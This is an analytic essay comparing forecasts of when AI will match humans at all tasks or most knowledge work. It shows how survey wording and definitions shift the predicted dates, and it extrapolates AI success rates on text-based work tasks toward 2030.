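Other groups expect AI to reach this level much sooner. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* looks at volunteers who had made predictions about AI in 2025. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030, and 90% expected it by 2040. About three-quarters had some professional or academic experience in AI, but most of those had five years or less.

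Kokotajlo now runs the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of rapid AI progress. Its *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* gives a median of 2030 for HLMI from what is apparently the same group of volunteers. But it defines HLMI as AI that is better than people at every *cognitive* task, whereas Epoch AI gives a definition that covers every task and seems to include robotics. So even for a single survey, it is unclear whether the forecasters were predicting machines that can do physical work.

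These forecasters predicted 2025 fairly well. Their combined predictions were about right for benchmark scores, too low for revenue, and too high for public attention to AI. This is a reason to take them seriously, but a prediction one year ahead mostly tests whether a trend will continue for another year, not whether it will lead to machines that can do everything by 2030.

In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander uses a less demanding definition of AGI: AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He gives it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He thinks there is an even chance that it would then take less than ten years for AI to actually do half of those jobs. For comparison, personal computers took about 20 years to go from being useful in most jobs to being used in them.

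Respondents to a survey from October 2026 expected AGI even sooner. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, the news site Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers about AGI, meaning systems that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. About 22% thought such a system already existed, 24% expected one within two years, and 19% expected one in three to five years. Yet 52% thought AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, so at least 18% must think both that it needs one and that AGI either exists or is at most five years away. Even if the respondents were typical of AI researchers, the sample is so small that the share of all AI researchers who think AGI already exists could plausibly be anything from 15% to 31%.

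### How much of the disagreement is about definitions

| | What AI has to do | Even-odds date |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers in Epoch AI's analysis | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2030 |
| Alexander | 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 2034 |
| AI Impacts, 2024 answers | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Beat top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |
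| AI Impacts, 2024 answers | Every occupation, better and more cheaply | 2098 |

Researchers from the same population gave both 2042 and 2098 for nearly the same event, so the difference between those dates comes largely from how the questions were worded. The volunteers, who gave 2030, and the researchers who gave 2042 answered almost identical questions, so they must disagree about how fast AI will improve or about what remains to be done.

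Differences in definition also don't explain why Alexander's date is later than the volunteers'. AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs should arrive before AI that can do every task, so he must expect slower progress than they do. For the institute's panel, leaving out physical work should make the date earlier than the one from AI Impacts, but requiring AI to beat the best tenth of professionals should make it later.

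Older forecasts also need careful comparison, because they may describe a different level of AI. Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave 2040 to 2050 for AI that could do *most* professions as well as a typical person. In 2024, researchers gave 2042 for AI that could do *every* task better and more cheaply. The dates are similar, but the 2024 researchers expected AI to be far more capable by then.

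Forecasters who use the same definition could still disagree about how fast AI will progress and what could change its pace. Alexander relies mainly on the growth of METR's time horizons. He thinks such AI could arrive sooner if AI speeds up AI research, though he says nobody knows how large that effect will be. It could arrive later if developers run short of computing power around 2028, if AI can't learn continuously on the job, or if improvement gets harder near the top of the human range, where there are fewer examples to learn from.

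Some forecasts can be checked fairly soon. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) extended their earlier work to more than 6,000 text-based tasks and 60,000 judgements by experienced workers. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, AI succeeded roughly 60% of the time in the spring of 2024 and more than 70% by the summer of 2025. They forecast success rates of 88% to 97% on most text-based tasks by 2030 if recent trends continue.

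Extrapolating the odds of success gives a similar figure, about 92% at the start of 2030. The odds are 1.5 to 1 at a 60% success rate and about 2.3 to 1 at 70%, so they grew by about 42% a year. At that rate, they would reach roughly 11 to 1 at the start of 2030.

But Mertens and colleagues count work as successful if its quality is *minimally sufficient*, meaning that a worker would accept it without necessarily preferring it to her own. An AI system could reach a 92% success rate by that standard and still do worse than most professionals. If the forecast comes true, it will be evidence against the view that AI would stall at office work, but it won't show whether the volunteers' date of 2030 for every task or the institute's 2050 was closer to correct.
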